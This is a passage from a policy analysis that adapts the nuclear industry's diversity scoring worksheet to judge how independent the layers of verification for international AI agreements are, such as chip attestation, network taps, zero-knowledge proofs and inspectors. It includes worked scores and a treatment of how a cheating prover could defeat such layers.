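The nearest precedent comes from the nuclear industry. In *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning*, Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues (2021) compared AI systems with the safety requirements for digital equipment in nuclear plants, using the examples of cameras that read analogue gauges and cameras that watch for fire. They questioned whether two such systems could count as diverse, because developers often train them on public datasets that may overlap. But they studied AI that helps run a plant, whereas a verifier wants to check AI that someone else runs. Researchers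 at Idaho National Laboratory have also studied whether generative AI can help engineers do D3 assessments, which is the reverse of applying the method to AI.

*Towards Identifying and Closing Gaps in Assurance of Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2020) recommends diverse redundancy in self-driving cars as a defence against CCFs and gaps in knowledge. It treats the correlation between components' failures as the main factor in how much diversity helps. A good definition for AI verification should therefore direct the analyst to whatever could make two layers miss the same violation.

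### Choosing what to compare

The attributes compare two systems, so the analyst has to decide where each one begins and ends. A network tap only copies data. A computer then analyses the copy, and someone decides whether the result indicates a violation. If the same computer also analyses readings from a power meter, an analyst who compares only the tap and the meter will overstate the difference between the two systems.

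The comparison should therefore cover each chain in full, from the evidence to the verdict, much as a reactor channel runs from a sensor to a shutdown signal. Both chains should also be able to detect the same violation, because otherwise neither can back up the other.

### Design

Design diversity would mean that verification layers establish a fact in fundamentally different ways, mainly cryptographic proof, physical measurement and human testimony. Cryptographic proof includes attestation and methods that let a computer produce a mathematical certificate that it ran a calculation correctly. A network tap counts as physical measurement because a separate device observes the chips instead of relying on data the chips generate about themselves.

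Under this definition, a tap and an attestation feature meet the strongest criterion because they use different technologies. A tap and a power meter use different approaches within one technology. Taps on every chip and taps at the edge of a cluster differ only in architecture.

A chip's signed record and an engineer's eyewitness report are clearly diverse, because someone who steals the signing key can forge the record but can't change what the engineer saw. But if an interviewer asks what a cluster ran last month and the engineer looks up the answer in the prover's scheduling system, the testimony comes from the prover's own record. Testimony deserves credit as a different technology only if the engineer has some other way of knowing.

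The nuclear score's inherent credits also need care when applied to AI verification. An analogue backup in a reactor runs no program, so an analyst can reasonably assume that its logic differs from a computer's. The sensors in AI proposals are analogue only at the point of measurement. A program must then estimate computing from power draw, and Baker and colleagues list the necessary modelling as an open research problem. The power-metering layer may therefore share logic with other layers. Writing about reactors, Preckshot similarly warns that different designs may still use similar elements.

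An auditor would ask for a diagram of each chain that marks every point where a program or a person interprets the evidence. For testimony, the auditor would also ask how each witness learned the facts.

### Equipment manufacturer

The manufacturer attribute would cover the companies that make the prover's chips and the verifier's monitoring devices. A power meter from an industrial instrument company and an attestation feature in an AI chip clearly meet the criterion of different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs. Network taps that two factories build from the same published drawings meet only the weaker criterion of different manufacturers of the same design.

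Two chip companies may also use the same foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Their chips have different circuits, but the same workers and machines produced them. Whether this counts as diversity depends on the fault. A mistake in one company's circuit design would not appear in the other's chip, but a defective production step or a deliberate change by someone at the factory could affect both.

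The worksheet cannot record this distinction, because an analyst either marks a criterion or leaves it blank. A cautious analyst would treat the chips as diverse against design errors but not against manufacturing faults, and would write down both findings. The relabelled circuit boards in the 1994 report are an easier case, because a single inspection could show that the boards were the same.

An auditor would ask for a parts list that names the foundry, the companies that packaged the chips, and the suppliers of any ready-made circuit blocks, because brand names alone would not be enough evidence. The auditor could also compare a scan of a finished chip with its design files, though Baker and colleagues include this check among the problems that still need research. Even a perfect comparison would show only that the factory had followed the design, so it could not rule out a mistake in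 the design.

### Logic processing equipment

Here the analyst would compare the processors that carry out the checks and any secure enclaves they contain. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that other software on the machine is not supposed to read or alter. The four criteria in the 2010 NRC report translate as follows:

- Different processing architectures: a conventional processor and a field-programmable gate array.
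- Different versions of one architecture: two generations of the same AI chip.
- Different component integration: an enclave inside the main processor and a separate security chip on the circuit board.
- Different data flow: a device that checks data as they pass and one that stores them for later sampling.

A simple circuit that hashes network traffic is clearly different from an enclave that signs a record of the chip's work, but two unlike processors that contain the same enclave design are harder to compare. Shared designs could become common, because Baker and colleagues call for carefully vetted, open-source designs for secure boot, Confidential Computing and tamper-proofing, which manufacturers would then build into leading AI chips. A public design may well be safer than several secret ones, since more people can examine it, but any flaw they miss will be in every chip that uses it.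 When two processors share an enclave design, the analyst should compare the enclaves and give little weight to the processors around them.

Shared software can also cancel the benefit of different hardware. Different processor architectures normally come with different compilers, but Preckshot cautions that two types of computer may run the same software. Cankaya's scheme creates strong pressure to share software because its three clusters have different components but must produce identical results. The easiest way to make them agree, down to the rounding errors, may be to run the same code on all three.

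An auditor would want to know the processor models, firmware versions, compilers and mathematical libraries used in each chain, and the origin of each enclave design. The auditor could test independence more directly by checking whether published vulnerabilities in one enclave also existed in the other. A record of shared flaws would be better evidence of how independent the chains are than a list of differences, although a record with none could just mean that few people had looked.

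### Function

Functional diversity would describe what a layer does to establish compliance, such as counting chips, re-running declared work or testing the finished model.

Suppose a prover trains a model for longer than the rule allows and declares a shorter run. The verifier can re-run samples of the declared work to see whether they reproduce the prover's intermediate results. It can also test the finished model's abilities to judge whether such a short run could have produced them. The two functions use different mechanisms, but either could expose the false declaration.

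Counting chips and re-running declared work look different, but neither may be a backup for the other. Re-running declared work will not reveal a hidden data centre, and an accurate chip count will not reveal that the prover lied about the work done at a known site. An analyst could therefore award two layers 30 points for different underlying mechanisms even though they don't detect any of the same violations.

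The nuclear definition does not prevent this mistake, because it allows functionally diverse systems to have overlapping safety effects but does not require it. One system can back up another only if their effects overlap. In one of Preckshot's examples, a system that injects liquid into the reactor for another purpose may also help cool it, which makes it useful as a backup. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for groups of AI models. Components with different functions can broaden what the group can do, but redundancy protects against failure when components with the same function respond differently to a disturbance.

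Whether two functions overlap also depends on the treaty's rule. If the treaty limits a country's total use of computing, the number of chips sets an upper bound on that total, and re-running work helps establish how much of it the declared projects used, so both layers help verify the same limit. If the treaty instead bans a certain kind of training, the chip count provides almost no evidence about compliance at known sites.

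The weakest functional criterion, a different response time, also has to be applied with care. A slow reactor backup is useful if the dangerous condition persists. In AI verification, chips that block unapproved work act immediately, whereas a whistleblower may come forward months later. A late report can still help the verifier punish a violation or stop a model from spreading further, but it can't prevent a training run that has already ended.

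The best evidence would be a chart like the one in a D3 assessment, with a row for each violation and a column for each layer. An auditor would ask what each layer should observe for each violation and give functional credit only where two layers could detect the same one.

### Life-cycle

The life-cycle attribute needs the least adaptation. It would cover who specifies, builds, tests, installs and maintains each layer. For example, two governments might each write their own technical specification, hire their own contractor and train their own inspectors. A misunderstanding in one project would then not spread directly to the other.

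Two firms that build monitoring devices to the same specification still meet the strongest criterion, different design companies. But if the specification defines an AI chip by its peak speed, both devices will ignore a new chip that falls just below the threshold, even if it is just as useful for training and however carefully the firms built the devices. The analyst can credit the firms with making different construction errors, but should assume that they share any error in the specification.

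The ranking under this attribute may not carry over either. Using different testers and installers is the weakest of the four criteria and earns 7 points. But in AI verification, installers decide which machines a layer can observe. If one contractor fits both the network taps and the power meters from an outdated floor plan, a row of servers may end up with neither. The two devices could then share a blind spot even if they came from different companies and measured different things. For a verifier, using different installers could matter more than using different designers.

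An auditor would ask for each specification's authors and revision history, along with lists of staff, subcontractors, trainers and test plans. Organisation charts would not be enough, because two independent firms can hire the same consultant. Some contact between the teams is acceptable, since it can help them correct mistakes in the requirements.

### Signal

Signal diversity would concern the evidence that a layer uses, such as power draw, network traffic, declared logs or interview answers. Power draw and network traffic meet the strongest criterion because they are different quantities that the verifier senses through different physical effects. The amount and content of the traffic, both read by one tap, would meet the middle criterion. A second set of power meters would meet the weakest.

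Measuring both power draw and network traffic is also a clear practical example of diversity. An undeclared job that sends little data between servers would be hard to find in the traffic but could still use a noticeable amount of electricity.

Power and temperature show how the definition can mislead. An electrical meter and a thermometer work in different ways, so they also meet the strongest criterion, worth 43 points. But almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a job too small to stand out in the power readings will probably not stand out in the temperature readings either. Adding a thermometer is therefore a good defence against a broken power meter but a poor one against a violation that a working power meter would miss.

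Two different sensors may also send their readings to one log. If the log loses an hour of data, the verifier loses both signals for that hour. If the log's clock is wrong, both sets of readings could appear to match the wrong job. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes the same problem among AI systems that vote on a decision but share sources outside the models, such as measurement streams, search indexes and software tools. Debate or statistical diversity among the models does not protect the group if every model receives the same faulty evidence. The analyst should likewise count only the paths that stay separate all the way to the verdict, so two sensors that share a log count as one signal.

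Declared logs need separate treatment because they contain claims by the prover. A verifier can detect a lie in a log by comparing it with a power reading, but not by comparing it with another record that the prover's staff copied from the same database, even if the two records look different.

To establish signal diversity, an auditor would trace each reading from the sensor to the verdict. The trace should include the clocks, storage systems and network links along the way, and everyone who can alter the data. The auditor could also check past outages to see whether two signals have disappeared at the same time.

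### Logic

The logic attribute would cover the methods that turn evidence into a verdict, including proof systems, ordinary code and AI models. A program that applies fixed rules to a workload is clearly different from a language model that reads the workload's code and judges its purpose. The program may miss a violation that its rules don't cover, and the model may misread something that a simple rule would catch.

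Two cryptographic proof systems can use different algorithms and still depend on the same hash function or mathematical assumption. If someone breaks it, neither proof can be trusted. An auditor would therefore ask for the assumptions behind each proof as well as its source code.

For ordinary code, an auditor now has to ask who or what wrote it. Two firms may use the same AI model to write their code and so lose the kind of difference that Nogueira and colleagues found most useful. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) studied AI-written programs for three specifications alongside older programs written by people. Combining the AI-written programs could improve reliability, especially if they came from varied sources, but the gain depended partly on the programming language and the settings used to generate the code.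 The auditor should ask for the model, language and settings behind each code base. None of the 25 criteria covers the model or the settings.

The definition works least well when the verifier uses two AI models trained on similar data. The models may have different developers, code and internal structures, which would suggest a high score. Yet Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. A verifier should get no credit for using differently named models unless someone has also compared their mistakes.

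*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity* offers auditors a possible way to do this when developers refuse to disclose their training data. It uses repeated responses to 100 open-ended prompts to estimate how much 38 language models differ from one another, and reports that this diversity predicts correlated failure. This evidence would be indirect, since answering open-ended prompts is unlike spotting a treaty violation. The test also left out the tools and supporting software that a working verifier would use, so for a deployed system the auditor should compare the whole configuration, including each model's instructions, memory and tools.

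### What the list leaves out

Some of the hard cases fall between the criteria, and others involve dependencies that the list does not cover at all. The most important of these is the wording of the rule. In its 2024 guidance, the NRC says that redundant digital systems may be vulnerable to a CCF if they have any of the following:

- identical requirements or designs;
- identical copies of software;
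- unidentified dependencies, unintended interactions or unexpected collective behaviour, especially if the systems are interconnected or share resources.

The seven attributes deal directly with identical designs and software, but no criterion covers whether two systems have the same requirements. This is because Preckshot's lists for design and software rank the differences between two designs that meet the same requirements. Measuring different signals or using different functions can partly protect against a mistaken requirement, but neither is a difference in the requirement itself.

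For example, a treaty might limit the computing used to train a model but not say whether this includes the computing used to generate training data. If the parties later decide that it does not, every layer can work perfectly while the prover moves much of its computing into data generation. The parties can't give each layer its own wording, since a treaty has one text, but they could add a second rule against the same danger, such as a limit on what the finished model can do.

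The criteria also omit components shared deep in the supply chain. They mention manufacturers, processors and runtime environments, but not foundries, clocks, cryptographic libraries or the software that engineers use to design chips. Systems that differ in the listed attributes may still share any of these. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* notes that operators of large storage systems group copies of data by power supply, equipment rack and zone so that one local failure does not destroy every copy. The operators start from what the copies could share, rather than from how the systems differ, as the nuclear list does.

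The list also omits common political control. The life-cycle criteria cover companies and management teams, which is sensible if the concern is honest error. But one government may have authority over two competing companies. A government that wants to preserve a treaty for diplomatic reasons could also tell both its inspectors and its intelligence service to overlook an ambiguous finding. The two organisations might then give the same wrong verdict despite having different staff, methods and evidence.

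Finally, none of the criteria mentions training data. In conventional software, programmers specify what the system should do, so it makes sense to compare the programmers and their code. A machine-learning system learns much of its behaviour from examples. Al Rashdan and colleagues point out that developers cannot always determine how much two open datasets overlap. Overlap between training and test data can also make a system look better in tests than it is, because it may have already learned some of the test examples. Two verifier models could then share a weakness and still pass the tests that should have exposed it.

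### Would an eighth attribute help?

A "requirements" attribute would at least remind analysts to consider requirements. Adding one would be easy and probably worthwhile in Preckshot's original method, where the analyst argues in words, but it would help much less in the numerical score.

One problem is that anyone who added an attribute for different requirements would have to make up its weight. The existing weights depend on how often the surveyed designs used each attribute, but the 2010 survey did not record whether the systems had different requirements, and there is no body of working AI verification systems to survey.

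A larger problem is that, even with a perfect weight for the new attribute, a pair could pass when both systems follow the same flawed requirement. A pair that differs in every way the current worksheet allows gets 425 points, or 1.57 after normalisation. Suppose the new attribute is worth up to 100 points and this pair earns none of them because of the shared requirement. The pair still scores 1.57 if the mean stays at 271. If every surveyed strategy had earned the full 100 points, the mean would rise to 371, and the pair would still pass with 1.15.

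Addition is the wrong way to treat a dependency that can defeat both layers by itself. Let c be the probability that something they share causes both to miss a violation. If they otherwise miss violations independently with probabilities a and b, then

P(both miss) = c + (1 − c)ab.

With invented values of 0.1 for a and b and 0.05 for c, the result is 0.0595, or about 6%. Even if the layers were so complementary that they never missed the same violation for any reason not counted in c, the result would still equal c, or 5%.

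The omissions also differ too much to fit under one heading. Training data could become a new criterion under logic, because a verifier can choose models trained on different data, at least if the developers disclose it. All layers share the same treaty text, so every pair would score zero for diversity on it.

A separate list of shared dependencies would work better than an eighth attribute. For each entry, the auditor would record which layers depend on it, what would happen if it failed, and what else could detect the resulting violation. An entry that could disable every layer would need its own remedy, whatever the pair's score. The NRC's conditions on shared resources and maintenance tools already work roughly this way. Its reviewers also check whether a modification could reduce a plant's redundancy, diversity, separation or independence. An AI verifier would have to update the list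 after every important change.

The fourth premise is therefore only partly true. All seven headings lead to useful questions about AI verification, especially function and signal, because they make the analyst consider specific violations. But the ranks and inherent credits reflect reactor equipment, and there is no good reason to assume they suit AI layers. Even with better ranks, the list would miss some of the dependencies most likely to affect every layer at once.

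The following table gives a working version of the seven attributes for an auditor to use alongside the list of shared dependencies.

| Attribute | Meaning for AI verification | Evidence to request | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Cryptographic proof, physical measurement or human testimony | Diagram of each chain from evidence to verdict; how witnesses learned the facts | Testimony that repeats the prover's records |
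| Equipment manufacturer | Makers of the chips and monitoring devices | Parts list down to the foundry; comparison of finished chips with design files | Two chip companies that use one foundry |
| Logic processing equipment | Processor families and secure enclaves | Firmware, compilers and libraries; origin of the enclave design; history of shared flaws | Different processors with the same enclave |
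| Function | Counting chips, re-running work or testing the model | Chart of which layers can detect which violations | Functions that have no violation in common |
| Life-cycle | People who specify, build, test, install and maintain the layer | Specification history; staff, subcontractors and trainers; test plans | Two firms that build to one specification |
| Signal | Power draw, network traffic, declared logs or interviews | Path of each reading, including clocks and storage; record of outages | Two sensors that feed one log |
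| Logic | Proof systems, code bases and verifier models | Cryptographic assumptions; AI models and settings used to write code; comparison of verifier models' mistakes | Two verifier models trained on similar data |

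## Scoring three pairs of AI verification layers

Once each attribute is defined for AI verification, an analyst can fill in the NRC worksheet for a pair of layers. The three pairs below are hypothetical. Their scores illustrate how the worksheet works but are not findings about real systems, because the weights and the threshold come from nuclear practice and most of the layers have not been built.

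The arithmetic is the same as for reactors. For each attribute, the tables show the sum of the credited DCE weights, multiplied by the DAE weight. The analyst ticks the intentional differences, which the designers chose on purpose, and the formulas in the appendix to the NRC report add the inherent ones, which normally follow from those choices. These formulas differ slightly from the report's summary table. They also automatically credit different companies and manufacturers, but not a different underlying mechanism.

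### Attestation from two chip makers

Suppose each server contains an AI chip from one company and a conventional processor from another, and both sign a record of the software the server loads. The companies build their attestation units from the same published design, but one puts the unit inside its main chip and the other puts it on a separate chip. Each unit has its own firmware. A verifier might call the two signatures independent, since a forger would seem to need to break both companies' products.

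| Attribute | Ticked by the analyst | Added automatically | Weights | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Different architectures | None | 0.167 × 1.000 | 16.7 |
| Equipment manufacturer | Different manufacturers of the same design | None | 0.200 × 0.250 | 5.0 |
| Logic processing equipment | Different processing architectures; different component integration | None | 0.600 × 0.644 | 38.6 |
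| Function | None | None | 0 × 0.600 | 0 |
| Life-cycle | Different design companies | Different designers; different testers or installers | 0.700 × 0.683 | 47.8 |
| Signal | Same quantity, separate set of similar sensors | None | 0.167 × 0.867 | 14.5 |
| Logic | Different runtime environments | None | 0.200 × 0.733 | 14.7 |
| Total | | | | 137 |

The normalised score is 0.51, about half the suggested threshold. The pair gets no points for function because both chips do the same thing, and about a third of its points come from using two companies. Those points may overstate the pair's independence. Security researchers told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, so two companies with entirely different staff can both skip this testing and overlook the same kind of flaw.

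*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that anyone who relies on a secure enclave has to trust its vendor and its implementation. With two vendors, the verifier no longer depends on the honesty of one company. But both companies use the same published design, so a mistake in that design could let someone forge both signatures.

### Attestation and a network tap

The next pair combines a chip's signed record with a second layer that taps the network and re-computes samples of the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that could capture the traffic, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

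Under the AI definition of design diversity given earlier, these layers use different technologies, since one relies on cryptographic proof and the other on physical measurement. But the NRC's example of different technologies is analogue and digital equipment, and both layers are mainly digital. The table therefore uses the more cautious tick, for different approaches within one technology.

| Attribute | Ticked by the analyst | Added automatically | Weights | Points |
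|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Different approaches within one technology | Different architectures | 0.500 × 1.000 | 50.0 |
| Equipment manufacturer | None | Different manufacturers of fundamentally different designs | 0.400 × 0.250 | 10.0 |
| Logic processing equipment | None | Different processing architectures, component integration and data flow | 0.700 × 0.644 | 45.1 |
| Function | Different underlying mechanisms | None | 0.500 × 0.600 | 30.0 |
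| Life-cycle | None | Different companies, designers, and testers or installers | 0.700 × 0.683 | 47.8 |
| Signal | Different quantities sensed by different physical effects | None | 0.500 × 0.867 | 43.4 |
| Logic | None | All four criteria | 1.000 × 0.733 | 73.3 |
| Total | | | | 300 |

The normalised score is 1.11, or 1.17 if the analyst ticks different technologies instead. The three ticks contribute 107 of the 300 points, and the formulas add the other 193.

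Most of the automatic credits are plausible here, since a company that makes AI chips probably won't also make the taps. The credits for logic processing equipment are less plausible, because Cankaya allows the verifier to re-run the work on the same model of chip that the prover used. An analyst who withdraws those three credits gets 254 points, or 0.94, and the pair fails.

In Cankaya's safeguard for this case, a small trusted computer sends the chip the inputs of the calculation but withholds the result that the prover claims. A compromised chip therefore can't simply return that result. This makes shared hardware much less dangerous, but the safeguard earns no points because it is not a difference between the two layers.

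The score also doesn't measure how well each layer works by itself. Cankaya doubts that commercial vendors can protect attestation hardware against foreign governments or their own. If the prover could forge every signature, the tap would be the only working check, but the pair would still score 1.11.

### A proof and inspectors that use one record

Suppose the prover keeps a training record that lists the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. One layer is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the model, that the recorded steps lead to the recorded result. In the other layer, human inspectors read the record and judge whether the training was allowed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar review, in which someone logs the training data and checks that the data comply with restrictions on research.

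A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on trusted hardware, so a flaw in a chip's enclave would not undermine it. However, generating one takes a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or fragments of text. A training run involves a vast number of passes, so the verifier could probably check only a sample of them.

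| Attribute | Ticked by the analyst | Added automatically | Weights | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies | Different architectures | 0.667 × 1.000 | 66.7 |
| Equipment manufacturer | None | Different manufacturers of fundamentally different designs | 0.400 × 0.250 | 10.0 |
| Logic processing equipment | None | Different processing architectures, component integration and data flow | 0.700 × 0.644 | 45.1 |
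| Function | Different underlying mechanisms | None | 0.500 × 0.600 | 30.0 |
| Life-cycle | None | Different companies, designers, and testers or installers | 0.700 × 0.683 | 47.8 |
| Signal | None | None | 0 × 0.867 | 0 |
| Logic | None | All four criteria | 1.000 × 0.733 | 73.3 |
| Total | | | | 273 |

The normalised score is 1.01, so the pair passes. Suppose the rule allows 40 days of training, and the prover trains for 60 but ends the record at day 40. The recorded steps took place, so the proof is valid. The inspectors read about a lawful 40-day run and approve it. One false record has defeated both layers, and the same trick would work every time. A power meter or a network tap might reveal the other 20 days, but a third check of the same record would not.

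### How firm the scores are

The appendix to the NRC report gives a third constant, 286, in its spreadsheet instructions, in addition to the conflicting 271 and 259. Two of the formulas it prints for readers to copy also contain mistakes. One gives different designers the weight that belongs to different companies, and the other adds up the life-cycle criteria instead of the logic criteria. The appendix's worked example uses the correct weights, so the mistakes affect only readers who copy the printed formulas.

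| Change | Two chip makers | Chip and tap | One record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant of 271) | 0.51 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Constant of 259 | 0.53 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Constant of 286 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Printed formulas copied exactly, with their constant of 286 | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| No credit under the two equipment attributes | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| No automatic credit | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

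Whether the pair that shares a record passes depends on which constant the analyst uses. The pair also fails, with a score of 0.90, if the analyst decides that checking a record and reading it are the same underlying mechanism.

In the last row, the pair from two chip makers moves from last place to first, which shows that the ranking depends on the automatic credits. The move doesn't mean that two chip makers are the best choice, because for that pair the analyst had to tick differences that the formulas add automatically for the others.

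The automatic credits also magnify disagreements about a single tick. The first table treats an AI chip and a conventional processor as different architectures because both are programmable digital chips. Another analyst might call them different approaches within one technology. The tick for different approaches is worth 33 points and also triggers the automatic credits. If the analyst then drops the tick for the same design, which contradicts one of these credits, the score rises from 0.51 to 0.89 even though the chips have not changed.

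### A surplus under one attribute can hide a gap under another

The pair with the tap scores only 27 points more than the pair that shares a record. It gains 43 points for different signals and loses 17 for the weaker design tick. That gap is small compared with the spread of 64 that the NRC gives for its surveyed designs, but only the pair with the tap has any evidence from outside the prover's record.

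A higher threshold would not solve this. Signal accounts for at most 87 of the 425 possible points, so two layers that take all their evidence from one source can still reach 338, or 1.25. Signal is worth more than any other attribute, so a pair can score zero on any one attribute and still pass.

The NRC advises analysts to match the criteria to the postulated failures. An analyst who did so would reject the pair if those failures included a false record, whether the total was 0.8 or 1.2.

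A minimum for every attribute would be an improvement. If a pair had to score above zero under all seven, only the pair with the tap would pass, because two chip makers have no functional diversity and the layers with one record have no signal diversity. The rule is crude, though, because meeting even the weakest criterion under an attribute satisfies it. For example, a second set of similar sensors would count as signal diversity. Baker and colleagues instead keep strengths from offsetting weaknesses by judging a whole verification regime on its weakest question.

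### Automatic credit assumes reactor equipment

The automatic credits are a reasonable default for an analogue reactor system paired with a digital one. When one layer is a team of inspectors, the same formulas still give credit for differences in processing architecture, component integration and data flow. These differences exist only because a person is not a computer, and they don't help the inspectors detect a false record.

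The pair that shares a record scores 0.80 without the credits under the two equipment attributes. Three of the four logic credits have the same problem. Inspectors do reason differently from a proof system, but it means little to say that they have a different runtime environment, order of execution or functional representation. Removing those three credits as well lowers the score to 0.64.

The NRC expects users to check the automatic credits and lets them switch off any that don't apply. Its example is a plant that buys both systems from one manufacturer, which the user can look up. The NRC has no corresponding advice for a layer made up of people, so the analyst has to decide which of the 12 automatic credits to keep. Two careful analysts could easily reach scores on opposite sides of the threshold.

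### No deployed designs from which to derive weights

There is no basis yet for deriving new weights for AI verification, though they would be the obvious remedy. The NRC could at least count differences in surveyed strategies that included seven nuclear plants, but AI verification has no comparable set of working systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework for AI audits whose most demanding level includes hardware attestation, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's creators call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

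The nearest thing to a count is a table in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that compares the mechanisms in eight proposals for international agreements:

| Mechanism | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 of 8 |
| Inspections at short notice | 6 of 8 |
| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 of 8 |
| On-chip verification | 4 of 8 |
| Off-chip verification | 4 of 8 |
| Moving chips into monitored facilities | 1 of 8 |

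An analyst could turn these counts into weights by the NRC's method, but the weights would measure what researchers recommend, not what has worked. Some of the proposals also share an author. The weights could also be misleading. Moving chips into monitored facilities, in the last row, would get the lowest weight of the six, even though *How to Catch a GPU* builds its own control regime on it because the other mechanisms are easier to apply there. The table also counts mechanisms rather than differences between them, so it could not supply a weight for signal or function.

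Export controls may produce the first real records of how well verification methods work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes them as an opportunity to test mechanisms that could later support international agreements. It treats remote video inspections of data centres, and audits of how exporters check their customers, as relatively established. Short-notice requests for buyers to return chips would be new. If inspectors recorded which violations each method missed, they could begin to measure how often two methods fail together, which would be more useful than counting how often the methods are used.

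The weights may matter less than the threshold. The three pairs stay in the same order if all seven attributes have the same weight, with DCE weights summing to 2.0 for two chip makers, 4.3 for the chip and tap, and 4.0 for the pair that shares a record. But nobody can say whether 4.0 is enough, because no one has found an acceptable group of AI verification systems to compare it with.

### What the worksheet does well

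The worksheet is good at exposing weak claims of diversity that depend on using two suppliers. The pair of chip makers scores below 1.0 in every test above, including the generous reading that gives it 0.89. Similarly, in the NRC's own worked example, a typical reactor protection system scores 0.56 by itself, so the plant's owner designs an analogue backup that scores 1.28. A verifier could likewise treat the low score for two chip makers as a reason to look for a layer that does something different.

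People who use the worksheet also have to state exactly what they mean by "independent". For the chip and tap, they split the claim of independence into 15 statements, each of which can be disputed. For example, a critic who suspects that the verifier re-runs the work on the same model of chip the prover uses can ask for the parts list.

The subtotals are more useful than the total here, because an auditor who saw only the score of 1.01 would have no reason to reject the pair that shares a record. If the auditor also saw the zero for signal, they would ask where each layer gets its evidence and find that both use the same record.

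## Deliberate attack and other ways to test independence

A prover can defeat a pair of layers that scores 1.01 by forging one training record. The NRC would not call this a CCF, because it reserves that term for hidden design defects and treats attacks separately. If an applicant describes features that protect a safety system against cyberattack, NRC reviewers check only that the features do not make the system less reliable or interfere with its work, not whether they would stop an attacker. The applicant should still make sure that no electronic path lets an outsider in.

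This division makes sense at a nuclear plant, where the owner and the regulator both want the protection system to work. In AI verification, the owner of the building may be the attacker, so the fifth premise, that the attributes still work when the prover tries to cheat, needs its own test.

### How cheating differs from a fault

Preckshot points out that a hidden fault in a protection system has serious consequences only if the plant needs the system after it has failed and before anyone repairs it. That timing is normally a coincidence, but a cheating prover can arrange it, for example by waiting until a monitoring device is out of action.

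Multiplying probabilities also stops making sense. Two unrelated faults rarely disable two systems at once, but a prover who knows a way past each layer can use both on the same day. The verifier's protection is then the cost of doing so:

cost of defeating both = the smaller of (cost of A + cost of B) and (cost of the cheapest shared weakness).

Suppose a prover would need to spend $10 million to defeat an attestation feature and $20 million to defeat a network tap (both figures are invented).

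| Arrangement | Cheapest way to defeat both layers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers rely on the prover's record, and one contractor installs both | Falsify the record | $1 million |
| Neither relies on the record, but one contractor installs both | Bribe the contractor | $5 million |
| The layers share no weakness | Defeat each layer separately | $30 million |

Removing the shared record raises the cost by $4 million, and removing the shared contractor raises it by another $25 million. In the first row, using different processors, programming languages and manufacturers would not raise the cost. A sum of differences therefore can't measure resistance to cheating, and the fifth premise is false for the score.

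Diversity can still make cheating harder when it removes the shared weakness that is easiest to exploit, or when defeating each layer takes different skills, equipment or accomplices, so that the prover can't reuse its work. Variety between sites helps for the same reason. If 50 data centres use the same model of tap, the prover needs to find a flaw only once to exploit it at all 50.

However, two different products give little extra protection if the same kind of access defeats both. Research published since 2025 has shown that one class of physical attack can affect attestation from several vendors.

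A prover can also attack by causing false alarms until the verifier stops taking a layer seriously. In reactors, unwanted actions are usually easy to notice because the equipment visibly starts working. But the NRC warns that if only part of an emergency system starts while the display shows full success, operators may take longer to understand the problem than if nothing had started. Similarly, a verifier will probably notice when a layer stops reporting, but may trust one that keeps sending plausible but false results.

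### Equipment that neither side trusts

Arms-control inspectors have long had a similar problem. When an inspector measures radiation from a nuclear warhead, the inspector has to know that the instrument works (authentication), and the host has to know that it will not reveal the warhead's design (certification). One solution is an information barrier, a device that makes a detailed measurement but displays only a simple result, such as yes or no. Either side could tamper with the device, so neither wants to rely on one that only the other has handled.

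Random selection is one way to authenticate such devices. Suppose the host supplies ten identical units, and the inspector picks one to use and takes the other nine away to examine. Assume that examination always reveals tampering. If the host has tampered with one unit, the host succeeds only if the inspector picks that unit to use, a chance of 1 in 10. If the host has tampered with two or more, the inspector will always examine at least one of them.

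This works because the units are alike. If there were ten different designs, the inspector would learn very little about the tenth by examining the other nine. A verifier of AI agreements who buys monitoring devices has the same conflict, because identical devices are easier to authenticate by sampling but share their flaws. Two or three designs, with many copies of each, would be a reasonable compromise.

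*Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The processor's designers did not expect anyone to use it for inspecting warheads, so they had no reason to hide a backdoor in it for that purpose. It is also simple enough to inspect much more thoroughly than a modern processor. None of the 25 diversity criteria covers how a component's age limits what an attacker could have planned. Using old processors could work for simple AI monitoring devices, but a processor as old as the 6502 could not re-run AI training.

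### Assuming that the shared part fails

Preckshot's procedure of postulating failures handles cheating better than the diversity attributes do, because the analyst does not need to know whether a block fails because of a bug or a bribe. For a verification layer, the most harmful output to assume is usually a plausible report of compliance, which is also what a cheating prover would want.

The same procedure works on the three pairs scored earlier. Suppose, as before, that the prover trains a model for 60 days when the rule allows 40, and that it restarts its servers daily, so the chips have to sign a new record of the software each day. The analyst assumes one failure at a time and writes down what could still reveal the extra 20 days.

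| What fails | Two chip makers | Chip and tap | Proof and inspectors with one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prover's record omits the last 20 days | Both sets of signatures | Signatures and unexplained traffic | Nothing |
| The AI chip's maker helps the prover | The other company's signatures | The tap, if the re-run does not depend on a compromised chip | Inspectors, if the record is true |
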